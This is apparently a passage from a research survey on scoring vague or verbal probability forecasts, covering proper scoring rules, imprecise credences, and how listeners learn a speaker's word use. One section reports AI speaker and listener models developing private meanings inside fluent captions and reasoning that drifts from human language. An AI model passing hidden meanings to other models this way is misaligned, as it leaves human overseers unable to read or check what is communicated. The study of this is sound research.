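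Yeh and colleagues tested the rewriting method on five models. When they used repeated sampling as the source of confidence, the method reduced the average gap between perceived confidence and accuracy by 50% on questions about exam subjects, 59% on reading comprehension and 45% on common misconceptions. Telling the models to hedge when unsure usually changed the gap little. On the misconception questions, for example, it reduced Qwen3-8B's gap from 0.44 to 0.41, while the rewriting method reduced it to 0.25.

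Much of this improvement probably comes from making overconfident answers sound less sure, whether they were right or wrong. On the misconception questions, the models were right about 49% of the time, but their wording suggested 83% confidence. After rewriting, the chance that a correct answer sounded more confident than an incorrect one rose only somewhat, from 0.61 to 0.66 on those questions and from 0.50 (no better than guessing) to 0.59 on reading comprehension.

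No people read the rewritten answers. The three models that rated the hedges also judged whether the hedges had worked, so the results show that the method changes how those models interpret an answer. The models' ratings correlated well (0.85) with human ratings collected by Tao and colleagues, but the prompt included examples from the same research of how people rate certain phrases. The correlation also doesn't show that the models disagree with one another as much as people do. Each of the three models gave three ratings, so some of the spread comes from random variation in the same model's repeated answers.

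When the confidence comes from repeated sampling, another problem is that the concentration equals the number of samples, 20, which has nothing to do with readers. If 16 of 20 answers agree, the program looks for hedges with a mean near 80% and a concentration near 20. If 80 of 100 agreed, it would look for the same mean but a concentration near 100, meaning phrases that readers agree about far more. Selecting by mean first limits the effect, but the number of samples still influences how much reader agreement the program looks for.

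### Does Faithfulness Divergence reward honesty?

Yeh and colleagues also introduce a measure called Faithfulness Divergence. It treats the Beta distribution as the audience's belief before the answer is checked, then updates that belief as if the audience had seen one more right or wrong answer. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and multiplies the result by the concentration. Lower values are supposed to mean more faithful communication.

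To test whether the measure is proper, suppose an answer has a 90% chance of being correct, and readers' average reading is also 90%, with a concentration of 10. If the answer is correct, the Faithfulness Divergence is

10 × (ln(1/0.9) − 1/10) ≈ 0.05.

If it is wrong, the value is

10 × (ln 10 − (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10)) ≈ 3.74.

The expected value is 0.9 × 0.054 + 0.1 × 3.736, or about 0.42. The table compares this with the expected values for two other wordings of the same answer.

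| Average reading | Concentration | If correct | If wrong | Expected Faithfulness Divergence | Expected Brier loss, averaged over readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.05 | 3.74 | 0.42 | 0.098 |
| 75% | 10 | 0.16 | 1.38 | 0.28 | 0.130 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.04 | 1.46 | 0.18 | 0.135 |

The wording that readers take to mean 75% gets a lower value than the one they correctly take to mean 90%, so the measure isn't proper. At this concentration, the best average reading would be about 76%. When the concentration is high, the measure is close to half the odds that readers gave against what happened. Its expected value is then lowest when the perceived odds are the square root of the true odds, so if the true odds are 9 to 1, the best perceived odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. A speaker trying to minimize the measure would choose wordings that readers took to mean a chance closer to 50% than she believed.

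The last row shows a second bias. Readers have the right probability on average but disagree widely, and the expected value falls from 0.42 to 0.18. The Faithfulness Divergence approaches zero as the concentration does, whatever the average reading and whether or not the answer is correct. The Brier loss averaged over readers ranks the three wordings in the opposite order. Bengs and colleagues describe both tendencies in losses for distributions over probabilities. Some losses push a learner towards distributions that are too narrow, and others towards ones that are too flat.

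Yeh and colleagues intended the measure to penalize agreement on a wrong answer, reasoning that an audience with a firm belief is more surprised to learn that it was wrong. But readers can disagree with each other without any of them being in doubt. If half the readers take a phrase to mean 5% and the other half 95%, the fitted distribution looks like a weakly held belief in 50%, even though each reader is quite sure and half of them will be very surprised by the outcome.

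The evidence for the measure has a similar weakness. Yeh and colleagues compared four groups of answers and rejected the average Brier loss because it didn't put them in the expected order. The Brier loss gave a worse score to wrong answers that sounded 66% confident, on which readers disagreed, than to right answers that sounded 45% confident, on which they agreed more. That ranking is reasonable, since the wrong answers' average reading was further from the truth. Faithfulness Divergence reverses it because readers disagreed more about the wrong answers.

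Yeh and colleagues present Faithfulness Divergence as a relative measure for diagnosis, "not as a proper scoring rule or a training objective", and say it should be read alongside measures of calibration. One can improve while the other worsens. When they used the confidence of the wording to rewrite answers to the exam questions by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.152 to 0.128, but Faithfulness Divergence nearly doubled, from 0.58 to 1.12. The reductions in Faithfulness Divergence of up to 66% that they report elsewhere are therefore weaker evidence of honest wording than the fall in calibration error, because sounding less sure than warranted or using hedges that readers interpret differently can also lower Faithfulness Divergence.

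## Can a vague forecast be scored as a range instead of a number?

The forecasters in earlier sections had an exact probability in mind, and the problems arose when they put it into words. A forecaster can also be vague because she has no exact probability. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) describes someone who knows that three of the ten balls in an urn are red but knows nothing about the colors of the other seven. The chance of drawing a red ball is at least 30%, but her evidence doesn't single out any number between 30% and 100%.

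Statisticians and philosophers represent a vague belief as a set of probabilities, or *credal set*, containing every probability that the evidence leaves open. For a yes-or-no event, this set is usually a range, such as "between 60% and 80%", but it can have gaps. If a factory makes only two kinds of trick coin, one with a 25% chance of landing heads and the other with a 75% chance, the set for a coin of unknown kind contains 25% and 75% but nothing in between.

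A codebook range classifies a single exact belief, but a forecaster whose belief is itself the range 60–80% has no more exact number in mind. She also doesn't consider some parts of the range more probable than others, so she has no average to report.

The philosopher Jim Joyce thinks that evidence can require a belief to be a range of probabilities instead of a single number. *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield 2017) discusses his argument using a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 5% to 95%. According to Joyce, someone who settles on 50% acts as if she had a reason to rule out the other chances, when she has none.

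### Why no score makes the true range the best report

A forecaster who believes a range of probabilities can say that one report is better than another only if it has the better expected score at every probability in the range. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the chance is 60–80% can tell that reporting 70% is better than reporting 95%. She can't choose between 65% and 75%, because 65% is better if the chance is 60% and 75% is better if it is 80%.

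Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove that no score can then make honesty strictly best for everyone. The main step needs only two forecasters:

1. One believes 60–80%. For honesty to be her best policy, every probability in her range must find the report "60–80%" at least as good as any other. One of those probabilities is 70%. So if the chance is 70%, "60–80%" must have an expected loss no higher than "70%" has.
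2. The other believes exactly 70%. For honesty to be strictly best for her, "70%" must have a lower expected loss than every other report, including "60–80%".

These requirements contradict each other. Allowing ties doesn't help much. The two reports would have to tie at 70%, and by the same reasoning "60–80%" would have to tie with the honest number at every probability in the range. But the expected loss of a fixed report is a straight-line function of the event's probability, while the expected Brier loss of an honest number is the curve p(1 − p). Singh and colleagues conclude that a score that never punishes honesty must ignore what the forecaster reports. (Strictly, it could still give a worse score to reports of exactly 0% or 100%.)

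A forecaster might compare reports in another way, such as by their worst expected loss over her range. An earlier theorem covers this case too. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011; philosophers usually cite the 2012 version) that no continuous, single-number score for ranges is strictly proper. They assumed that the forecaster minimizes her expected loss when her range is a single number, and that she never rejects a report for one that does no better in any outcome.

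Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalize the theorem, and their proof shows why it holds. Suppose two ranges carry the same loss if the event happens. One of them must do at least as well as the other if it doesn't happen, so a forecaster who believes the other can report that one instead and never score worse. A strictly proper score therefore needs a different loss for every range when the event happens. But a range has two ends that can move separately, while a loss is a single number. If the loss changes continuously with the range, some ranges must share the same loss, just as some places on a map must share the same altitude. Allowing infinite losses or a few sudden jumps doesn't change this. The score would have to be discontinuous somewhere in every neighborhood of ranges, however small.

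Seidenfeld and colleagues use an example that shows how scoring a range can fail. Suppose the scorer grades a range by its more favorable end, which is the top if the event happens and the bottom if it doesn't. "60–80%" then gets a loss of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. "0–100%" gets a loss of zero either way, so every forecaster does best by claiming to know nothing. If the scorer tries to fix this by adding the width of the range to the loss, "60–80%" gets 0.24 or 0.56, but a single 70% gets only 0.09 or 0.49, so forecasters do best by never reporting a range.

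Seidenfeld and colleagues did find a method that works for forecasters who judge reports by their worst expected loss. It uses two versions of the Brier score. The first adds a penalty of 1 if the event doesn't happen. For a forecaster whose range is 60% to 80%, the worst case is then always the low end, so her best report is 60%. The second adds the penalty if the event does happen, and her best report is 80%. The two scores have to stay separate, with the second used only to break ties in the first. If the scorer adds them together, reporting 60% for both ends gives a worst expected loss of 1.48, against 1.52 for the honest range. That makes the method hard to use with money, since the forecaster would add the two payments together.

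### Is the belief at fault, or the score?

These theorems matter to philosophers such as Joyce who think rational beliefs are the ones that best serve the aim of accuracy. If accuracy can never favor a range over a number, it can't explain why anyone should hold a range.

Schoenfield's theorem shows that, given three assumptions, any range for a yes-or-no question is exactly as accurate as some single probability, whether or not the event happens. She assumes that accuracy is a number with fixed limits, that it changes smoothly for single probabilities, and that no coherent belief is *dominated*, meaning never more accurate than some alternative and sometimes less. Single probabilities cover every possible level of accuracy, so one of them must match the range if the event happens. If the two differed in accuracy when the event didn't happen, one would dominate the other, so they must match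 in that case too. For example, if "60–80%" scores the same as 70% when the event happens, it also scores the same when it doesn't.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, drawing on Schoenfield's work, reach a similar result from different assumptions. They require only that an honest forecaster find her own belief acceptable, even if others are equally acceptable. Any sensible score then has to treat each range as a single number inside it. If that number is the midpoint, for example, "0–100%" and "50%" always get the same score. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler admit that such a score is useless to an experimenter who wants to know which of the two someone believes.

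Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler describe three reactions to the conflict. One, which Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb told them they would choose, is to keep accuracy and reject imprecise belief. Another, Joyce's, is to stop measuring the accuracy of a range with one number. If the event happens, the inaccuracy of 60–80% might be the whole range from 0.04 to 0.16. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler object that giving up single numbers would undermine most existing arguments from accuracy, including those for obeying the laws of probability. Schoenfield adds that it wouldn't help defend ranges centered on 50%. If heads and tails matter equally, such a range is as accurate when the coin lands heads as when it lands tails. So if it were more accurate than 50% in one case, it would be more accurate in both, and 50% would be dominated.

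Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler themselves drop the requirement that an honest forecast score strictly better than any other. They think a range reflects the quality of the evidence, which is different from accuracy. For example, one person may have flipped a coin many times and judged it fair, while another has never seen it. If both give a 50% chance of heads on the next flip, their forecasts are equally accurate. But after five heads in a row, the first person should hardly change her forecast, while the second probably should change his.

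Schoenfield is more skeptical. She concludes that if ranges are ever rational, concern for accuracy can't be the reason, and she doubts that sets of probabilities describe a distinct state of mind. The question remains open. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* points out that only some measures of accuracy, combined with some rules for choosing, support using ranges. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield observe that standard accuracy-based approaches let people switch between ranges and numbers without new evidence. They propose an alternative that lets someone arbitrarily narrow a range to a number but not widen a number into a range.

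A client may want to know how good the evidence is, whatever its connection to accuracy, and this gives the scorer a more practical problem. One option is to score only single numbers but ask the forecaster which numbers she would be willing to report. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, prove that under any strictly proper score, the reports that are best for at least one probability in her set of probabilities make up exactly that set, including any gaps. But the score gives her no reason to list them all, and if she has to submit one forecast, it reveals only one point in her range. A forecaster who guards against the worst case would report 60% for a range of 60–80% under the Brier score, because 60% is the point in the range closest to 50%.

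### Letting the decision-maker resolve the range

A range leaves its reader with a choice as well. Suppose the ambassador from the earlier evacuation example receives a forecast of 60–80%. This time, evacuating means a loss of 75, and staying means a loss of 100 if the attack comes. If she averages over the range, staying has an expected loss of 70, so she stays. If she prepares for the worst, staying has an expected loss of 80, so she evacuates. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) makes the general point that a set of probabilities doesn't determine a single ranking of actions.

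Singh and colleagues build their solution on this choice. Before the forecast, the decision-maker announces the rule she will use to resolve a range. She then applies that rule to the reported range and acts on the result, and the forecaster receives a share of the benefit. The forecaster can rank every possible report by applying the same rule to her own belief. An honest range always does at least as well as any other.

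But other reports can score equally well. A decision-maker who averages the range will act on 70% whether the forecaster reports "60–80%", "50–90%" or a single 70%. The forecaster can therefore make her evidence look better or worse than it is without changing her score, which Singh and colleagues describe as an opening for manipulation. Announcing a worst-case rule has a similar flaw. Under the Brier score, that rule turns any range starting at 60% into 60%, so the forecaster can choose the top of her range freely. Singh and colleagues prove that no single announced rule can avoid the problem if it respects unanimity, meaning that it ranks one action above another whenever the first is better under every probability in the range.

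Their remedy is to announce a lottery over rules and draw one after the forecaster has reported. Suppose the draw picks a weight w, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and turns a reported range from x to y into the single number

(1 − w)x + wy.

The decision-maker scores that number with the Brier score. The forecaster resolves her own range with the same weight, so for her the event's probability is 0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w. Let A be the error in the low end of her report, x − 0.6, and B the error in the high end, y − 0.8. Averaged over all the weights, misreporting adds

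(A² + AB + B²)/3

to her expected loss. This is zero only if both ends are correct. The table shows her expected loss for several reports, when she resolves her own range by the same rule as the decision-maker.

| She reports | Rule: average | Rule: worst case | Rule: random weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–80% | 0.210 | 0.240 | 0.207 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.210 |
| 50–90% | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.210 |
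| 60% | 0.220 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| 60–95% | 0.216 | 0.240 | 0.214 |

The honest range is the sole best report only when the weight is chosen at random. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a forecaster who believed the probability was 40–60%. Their proof covers a random choice among fixed weights, but not one that includes the worst-case rule. The proof also requires a decision with a different best action for every probability. The ambassador's decision wouldn't qualify, because she would evacuate at both 76% and 90%.

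The proof also assumes that when the draw picks the low end of the forecaster's report, she judges the result as if the event's probability were at the low end of her belief. But the draw has no effect on the event. If she treats them as unrelated and averages the Brier score over the possible draws, "60–80%" averages 0.0933 if the event happens and 0.4933 if it doesn't. A single 70% scores 0.09 and 0.49, which is better in both cases because lower Brier scores are better. The random weight varies the number that gets scored, and that variance adds to her average loss, just as disagreement among listeners does.

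The assumption makes more sense when a range combines the views of several people, an interpretation that Singh and colleagues also consider. Suppose one expert believes 60% and another 80%, and each supplies one end of the range. The scorer tosses a coin to choose an end and pays the expert who supplied it according to the Brier score. Each expert does best by being honest because the Brier score is a proper score. A single forecaster who is unsure of the probability has no such reason to change her view with the toss.

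### What would have to be true of "likely"

To apply the randomized score to words, the forecaster and the scorer would first have to agree on a range for each phrase, and they would need different phrases for different ranges. Directive 203 doesn't have enough phrases for this. If the scorer treats "likely" as the range 55–80%, "likely" is the best available term both for someone who believes 60–80% and for someone who believes exactly 70%, so the listener can't tell which belief the forecaster holds.

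The forecaster would also need to know how likely her listener is to use each way of weighting the range her word gives him, but not which one he will use this time. Without those probabilities she can't predict the word's effect, because he might take the middle, assume the worst or do something else. But if she knew he always took the middle, she could replace a narrow phrase with a wide one that has the same midpoint and lose nothing.

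Disagreement among ordinary listeners is not generally a substitute for the lottery. One client may read "likely" as 60% and another as 80%, but these readings come from their own habits of speech and needn't match the two ends of the forecaster's belief. For the substitution to work, she would also have to judge the first client's score as if the chance were 60%, and the second's as if it were 80%. If she wants the lowest average loss across her audience, their disagreement only adds to her loss, as in the previous section.

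No study has tried scoring real forecasters' phrases as ranges. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) describes the closest work, on scoring sets of probabilities, as mainly theoretical, with no complete procedure for finding out a decision-maker's attitude. A range may also be the wrong model for a word. Lyon's *Vague Credence* (2017) argues that beliefs are often vague to some degree, and that exact and imprecise probabilities represent two different aspects of them. Unlike the range 60–80%, which has exact ends, "likely" has no obvious point where it starts or stops applying. To score the word as a range, an office would have to set those boundaries itself, as codebook designers do.

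## What happens when listeners learn how a forecaster uses words?

A listener can interpret a forecaster's words without official probability ranges if he records what happened each time she used each one. If 80% of the events she called "likely" took place, he reads her next "likely" as 80%, whatever the word means to anyone else.

Suppose the record is long and the forecaster's beliefs are calibrated. The frequency recorded for a word is then m, the average of the beliefs she has used it for. Her expected Brier loss on any one forecast is still (m − p)² + p(1 − p). Averaged over all her uses of the word, (m − p)² is the variance of the beliefs that share it. Her overall expected loss is therefore

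the average of p(1 − p) + the average variance of beliefs within a word.

Here there is one listener, and the variance comes from the forecaster using one word for several beliefs, rather than from listeners reading one word differently as it did in the earlier section on disagreement.

Take a forecaster whose beliefs are 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%, equally often, and who has only two words. The average of p(1 − p) is 0.15, which is what she would lose if she had a separate word for each belief. With two words, her loss depends on how she groups them:

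| One word covers | The other covers | Learned readings | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30% | 70%, 90% | 20% and 80% | 0.160 |
| 10% | 30%, 70%, 90% | 10% and 63% | 0.197 |
| 10%, 70% | 30%, 90% | 40% and 60% | 0.240 |
| 10%, 90% | 30%, 70% | 50% and 50% | 0.250 |

The calculation doesn't depend on which word goes with which group. If she calls the 70% and 90% events "unlikely" and the others "likely", a listener with a long record of her forecasts reads "unlikely" as 80%, and her loss is 0.16 again. A listener who hasn't adjusted reads it as 20%. He is off by an average of 60 points for each word, which adds 0.36 to the loss and brings it to 0.52. Once he has adjusted, she scores better by separating probable events from improbable ones, whatever her words ordinarily mean.

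### Calibration drops out of the score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that an average Brier score equals the uncertainty of the events, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for *resolution*, which is how much the frequency of the event varies between forecasts. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives these parts by comparing the forecasts as issued, the same forecasts after recalibration, and a constant forecast of the overall frequency. With the swapped words and the unadjusted listener, these three score 0.52, 0.16 and 0.25. The uncertainty is therefore 0.25, the miscalibration penalty is 0.52 − 0.16 = 0.36, and the resolution is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, so the total is 0.25 + 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.52.

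A listener who learns from a forecaster's record recalibrates her words himself, so her score depends only on her resolution. Zhu and Ebert explain in a guide to forecast verification that statistical correction can repair calibration but can't improve resolution. If a forecaster says "likely" for both 10% and 90% events, the listener can't use her record to tell them apart.

The correction also adjusts for the forecaster's mistaken beliefs. If she says "almost certain" when she feels 95% sure, and those events happen 80% of the time, the listener learns to read the phrase as 80%. He is better informed than if he had shared her belief, but she is no longer penalized for her overconfidence and has less reason to notice it.

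*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends Murphy's split to every proper score and shows that a better-informed forecast has better resolution. But the best way to group beliefs under words can depend on the score. Suppose a forecaster's beliefs are 2%, 15% and 30%, equally often, and she again has two words. Under the Brier score, she should use one word for 2% and 15%, which adds 0.0042 to the expected penalty for each merged forecast, while merging 15% and 30% would add 0.0056. Under the log score, she should merge 15% and 30%, which adds 0.016, while merging 2% and 15% would add 0.030.

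### Why one code is as good as another

The philosopher David Lewis used signaling games to explain how words could get their meanings by convention. One player sees something the other can't and sends a signal. The other acts on the signal, and both gain if the action fits the facts. Any signal can stand for any fact as long as both players expect the same pairing.

Probability words can work this way. Once the listener reads two words as 20% and 80%, the forecaster does best by switching between them at 50%. In the four-belief example, the events then still happen 20% of the time after one word and 80% of the time after the other. The swapped code also sustains itself, and so does a useless code in which she picks her words at random. He learns to read both words as 50%, so she gains nothing on any given forecast by choosing more carefully.

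A stable code can also be informative without being the best available. If the four beliefs are 5%, 45%, 55% and 95%, using one word for the lower two and another for the upper two gives a loss of 0.1875. Using one word for 5% and the other for the remaining three would lower the loss to 0.1825. But once listeners read the words according to the first code, the forecaster can't improve any single forecast by changing her word.

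In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's standard economic model of such games, the players may want different things, but in a stable arrangement each message stands for an exact set of facts and leads to one action. In *Language Barriers*, Blume and Board ask what happens when the listener doesn't know which words the speaker can use. One of their examples fits forecasting closely because its penalty is the squared gap between the speaker's information and the listener's response. Suppose the speaker's belief is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%. Every speaker can say "possible", but only half can also say "likely".

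By Blume and Board's formula, a speaker with both words then says "likely" when her belief is above 62%, and the listener reads "likely" as 81% and "possible" as 43%. The 43% is a compromise between the 50% that "possible" averages from speakers who have no other word and the 31% it averages from those who do. If he knew that a speaker had both words, they could agree that she would switch to "likely" at 50%, and he would read "possible" as 25% and "likely" as 75%. A personal record would help him, since a single "likely" in it would show that she has the word.

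The same freedom to swap labels limits schemes that pay for forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. *Water from Two Rocks* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) describes a scheme that pays two forecasters more when they agree on the same question and less when their answers to different questions match. This stops them from earning money by always predicting success. If the forecasters' information is independent once the outcome is given, and some milder conditions hold, honesty pays strictly more than every joint strategy except relabeled versions of honesty. Two forecasters who both swapped "success" and "failure" would therefore earn as much as two honest ones. A listener with records of past forecasts and outcomes can detect the swap and reverse it, but the scheme can't because it has no outcomes to check against.

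### Personal vocabularies

People's vocabularies for probability differ so much that it may be worth learning each person's individually. *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995) describes an experiment in which 20 people came up with 111 different phrases for 11 probabilities shown as spinners.

Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick designed a scoring method that accounts for these differences in *Comparing the Calibration and Coherence of Numerical and Verbal Probability Judgments*. Each of their 21 participants used 11 phrases, consisting of "certain", "toss-up", "impossible" and eight they picked from a list of 64. Together they used 60 phrases, including 20 that only one person chose. The participants then judged 600 statements about geography, demography and history, half of them true, using words in one session and numbers in another. They also rated how well each of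 their phrases described different probabilities, and the researchers used these ratings to convert each person's words into numbers.

The nearly identical scores mentioned earlier came from this method. Their components also matched closely, which suggests that people separated true statements from false ones about as well with words as with numbers. The method doesn't depend on common usage, so someone who rated "doubtful" as a good description of 90% and used it that way would score no worse for it. Because the method takes a word's meaning from the speaker instead of learning it from outcomes, her miscalibration stays in the score. This let the researchers detect that people were more overconfident in words than in numbers.

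Even that comparison may make the numerical answers look better than they were. The measure of overconfidence left out the middle category, and participants answered "50%" more often than they said "toss-up". Budescu and Wallsten suspect that people with only a vague opinion choose 50% because they can defend it whatever happens.

Scores can also depend on how the scorer reduces a phrase's meaning for one person to a single probability. In a related experiment with colored balls and urns, Rapoport and colleagues compared people's judgments with the mathematically correct probabilities. When they converted each phrase to the probability it described best for that person, verbal judgments were more accurate on average than numerical ones. When they instead used a weighted average of all the probabilities the phrase could describe, people showed the same tendency to revise their opinions too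 little in both formats.

An ordinary listener tends to apply his own reading of a phrase, whereas a scorer can ask for the speaker's. In an experiment with pairs, which Budescu and Wallsten also describe, one person saw a spinner and described the chances to a partner, who then bid on a gamble. The partners generally read the phrases as closer to 50% than the speakers meant them. Karelitz and Budescu (2004), in *You Say "Probable" and I Say "Likely"*, tried to fix such misreadings by translating the forecaster's phrases into the listener's own terms. Participants in three studies judged the same events in words and in numbers, so the researchers could see which phrases different people used for the same event. If Ann says "a good chance" where Ben would say "probable", a translator can give Ben "probable". All the conversion methods they tried significantly reduced communication errors.

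Translation doesn't require a record of outcomes, so it can start as soon as two people have described some of the same events. It conveys the forecaster's belief, including any overconfidence.

### How quickly can a listener learn?

People pick up a speaker's habits quickly when they can see the probabilities she is describing. In *I know what you're probably going to say*, Schuster and Degen showed participants 20 short scenes in which an adult told a child about her chances of getting a gumball of a certain color from a machine whose contents were visible. When 60% of the gumballs were the right color, a "cautious" speaker said "might" and a "confident" one said "probably". Afterwards, participants expected the cautious speaker to say "might" at 60% and the confident speaker to say "probably". The difference remained in a second experiment with 25 scenes, in which both speakers used the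 two words equally often, so participants had learned more than which word each speaker preferred. In a third experiment, participants' interpretations of the words had shifted too.

*Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions* reports that people can form separate expectations for different speakers. *Working memory updating modulates adaptation to speaker-specific use of uncertainty expressions* finds that some listeners adapt more than others.

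Forecasters' clients have a harder task, because they see only whether each event happened. If a word's true frequency is 60%, the frequency observed over 20 uses will typically be off by about 11 points. In general, reading a word from n past uses adds m(1 − m)/n to the expected Brier loss. This penalizes a large vocabulary, which spreads the same record over more words. For the forecaster with beliefs of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%, and a record divided equally among her words, the expected losses are:

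| Past forecasts on record | Two words | Four words |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.176 | 0.180 |
| 28 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| 40 | 0.168 | 0.165 |
| Unlimited | 0.160 | 0.150 |

The listener does better with two words until she has 28 forecasts on record. Real vocabularies are much larger. Budescu and Wallsten mention an experiment in which many participants used more than 30 phrases, although the researchers had asked them to keep to 15.

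A short record can also make a forecaster look better than she is. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that estimates of how well a forecaster could score after recalibration are too optimistic when they are based on a finite archive. In the extreme case, she uses a new phrase for every forecast. The event then happens either 0% or 100% of the time for each phrase, so her recalibrated loss on past events is zero, although nobody could have learned anything from the phrases in advance. To prevent this, the scorer has to decide what probability each phrase stands for using only earlier forecasts.

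A sensible listener would start from a word's ordinary meaning and adjust it as he sees evidence, which gives the forecaster some reason to use the word in its ordinary sense. Suppose the listener starts by reading "likely" as 80% and gives that reading the weight of ten past cases, but the forecaster uses the word for events that happen 20% of the time. After ten forecasts he will read it as about 50%, and after 90 as about 26%. Over a long run, his slow adjustment adds about 3.8 to her total loss for that word, about as much as ten or eleven forecasts would add if he never learned.

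The forecaster's swapped words raise her loss again with each new client. In *Partial Language Competence*, Hagenbach and Koessler model players who understand only some messages and have correct but coarse expectations about the rest. Such a client might know only that half of the events she discusses happen, so he would read her unfamiliar phrases as 50%, for a loss of 0.25. A client who trusted the ordinary meanings of her swapped words would do much worse, with a loss of 0.52.

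Learned meanings don't always carry over to a new subject either. US weather forecasters had an official rule that "chance" of rain meant 30% to 50%. Budescu and Wallsten describe a study in which such forecasters took "chance" to mean 39% when it was about a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, and 18% when it was about life-threatening effects of a flu shot.

### Calibrated forecasts can still mislead

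A forecaster with a stake in the listener's decision can exploit his trust in her record. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study an expert whose client takes her forecasts at face value as long as they pass a calibration test. In their example, each day's weather has an 80% chance of being the same as the previous day's. They compare three sets of forecasts over ten days. The Brier losses below follow from their data:

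| Forecasts | Passes the test? | Brier loss | Loss after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful: 80% or 20% | yes | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Coarse: 60% or 40% | yes | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Extreme: 100% or 0% | no | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The coarse forecasts pass because it rained on three of the five days with a 60% forecast and two of the five with a 40% forecast. The extreme forecasts fail, but they contain more information. A listener who learned from the record would read "100%" as 80% and do as well as if the forecaster had given the true probabilities.

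Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run, an informed expert can pass the test with any forecasts that merge truthful ones in the right proportions. Suppose an analyst earns a commission whenever her client buys an asset, and he buys if its chance of outperforming others is at least 60%. The chance is 80% on half of all days and 20% on the other half. If she forecasts truthfully, he buys on half of all days. If she instead says "60%" on all of the 80% days and half of the 20% days, and "20%" on the rest, he buys on 75% of days. He can't detect this from his records, because 60% of the assets she rates "60%" do outperform. If she said "likely" instead of "60%", he would learn to read it as 60% and buy just as often.

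A proper score does penalize merging, which raises her expected Brier loss from 0.16 to 0.22. But this deters her only if she cares more about the score than the commission. The client can't protect himself just by tracking which actions have worked well in the past. Jain and Perchet show that against a broad class of such learning methods, the expert can get at least as much as she could under the calibration test, and sometimes more.

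### When speaker and listener learn together

So far only the listener has adapted. If the speaker adapts too, the pair can settle on meanings that nobody else shares. The main experiments with AI models use pictures and colors instead of probabilities, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) trains a listener both to identify what the speaker is describing and to use the speaker's word for it in future. Both objectives move the listener toward the speaker's usage, whatever it is.

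*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) measured how far pairs of speaker and listener models drift from human language. The speaker described one of two similar pictures, and the listener had to pick it out. When the models developed their own code from scratch, the listener chose correctly 98% of the time, but people who saw the same messages did no better than chance.

Fluent English didn't prevent the problem. In another version, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the picture. The researchers varied how much of each model the shared reward could change:

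| What training could change | Partner's success | People's success |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| Also how the speaker processes images | 92% | 90% |
| Also how the listener processes images | 96% | 88% |

In one test, the speaker chose the caption "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People had to guess which picture was meant, but the trained listener picked the right one. The speaker and listener had apparently given the caption an extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker. Checking the captions for grammar and truth would not have revealed this. Two forecasting models could likewise come to use "likely" to mean 40% while writing ordinary reports.

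Adding listeners doesn't necessarily keep a speaker's words close to their ordinary meanings. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026), models first learned human color words and then practiced communicating with one another. Interacting with many listeners tended to move the words further from human usage. More listeners can keep a speaker close to ordinary usage only if their own understanding of the words stays fixed, as it would for a model that is no longer being trained.

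Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove a related result about the reasoning a single model writes before it answers. If training rewards only correct final answers, the reasoning can drift any distance from human language without reducing the reward. Training a model to imitate a fixed body of text limits this drift. They also prove that restricting drift restricts the reward, but this doesn't show that keeping the reasoning in human language would do so, because their measure of drift covers the answers too. The highest reward goes to a model that always gives the most probable answer. Because people sometimes answer differently, such a model would count as infinitely far from human usage even if its reasoning were in plain English.

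Speakers can develop shorthand without making its meaning private. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trained models to describe images repeatedly in games with a listener, rewarding them when the listener understood and penalizing them for each word. The models developed shorthand as the games went on, and human listeners could still follow it. Models rewarded only for brevity produced messages that a simulated listener usually couldn't understand.

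## Can a language model turn free text into a properly scored forecast?

A language model can read far more text than a panel of people, so it could take over the job of turning a forecaster's words into numbers. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *ElicitationGPT*, built such a system around ChatGPT and tested it on students' reviews of one another's homework, treating the instructor's reviews as the truth. The model never judges how good a student's review is. It only lists points and checks what each text says about them:

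1. The model lists the points that the instructor's reviews of an assignment raise, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct.
2. For each homework, it records whether the instructor considered each point correct. The share of homeworks that are correct on a point becomes the point's *prior*, the probability someone would give it before reading a particular homework.
3. It reads the student's review in the same way, without seeing the instructor's. If the student doesn't mention a point, the system enters the prior.
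4. A proper score compares the student's numbers with the instructor's verdicts.

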